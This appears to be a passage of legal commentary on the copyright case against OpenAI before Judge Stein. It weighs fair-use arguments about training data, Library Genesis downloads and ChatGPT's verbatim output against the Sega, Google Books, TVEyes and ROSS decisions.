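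These figures help OpenAI on confinement. They are probably better evidence of ordinary use than any extraction experiment, because they come from what customers did. But they can't show that the articles and books are absent from the weights, since few customers ask a chatbot to reproduce a newspaper article. They also count only verbatim text, so they would miss the summaries that OpenAI says the authors now complain about.

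OpenAI cites *Sega* to argue that it took only unprotected patterns. Judge Stein can compare that claim with three recent opinions. Judge Chhabria rejected a similar argument under the second fair use factor. Judge Alsup accepted the training without requiring Anthropic to prove what its models had learned. The Third Circuit asked whether the copier could have used something else. OpenAI can reply that it needed a very large quantity of text, whereas ROSS had a free substitute that would have taught its software the same thing.

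The New York court has two California approaches to choose from in judging OpenAI's downloads from Library Genesis. Chhabria's treatment of Meta's downloads fits OpenAI's argument that all its copying was one fair use. The authors suing OpenAI would prefer Alsup's method. *Atari* supports Alsup, though it isn't binding in New York.

Stein must follow the Second Circuit, whose decisions in *Google Books* and *TVEyes* give each side some support. OpenAI needs him to treat ChatGPT's rare recitations separately from training, as the government urges. The publishers and authors benefit if he judges the copying by everything the finished product does, as the Third Circuit did with ROSS.

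In March, Stein had given the parties until November 6 to file their last briefs, according to *Summary judgment briefing gets pushed back in OpenAI MDL suit* (2026) on ChatGPT Is Eating the World, a blog that follows these lawsuits. That gave both sides time to argue about the *ROSS* appeal, which the Third Circuit decided 25 days after the motions were filed. Similar motions were due during 2026 in suits against Google, Stability AI and Nvidia. In *The Open Questions in U.S. Generative AI Copyright Litigation*, Cleary Gottlieb expects all these cases to depend on whether models help people create new work or replace the originals by giving access to their protected expression.
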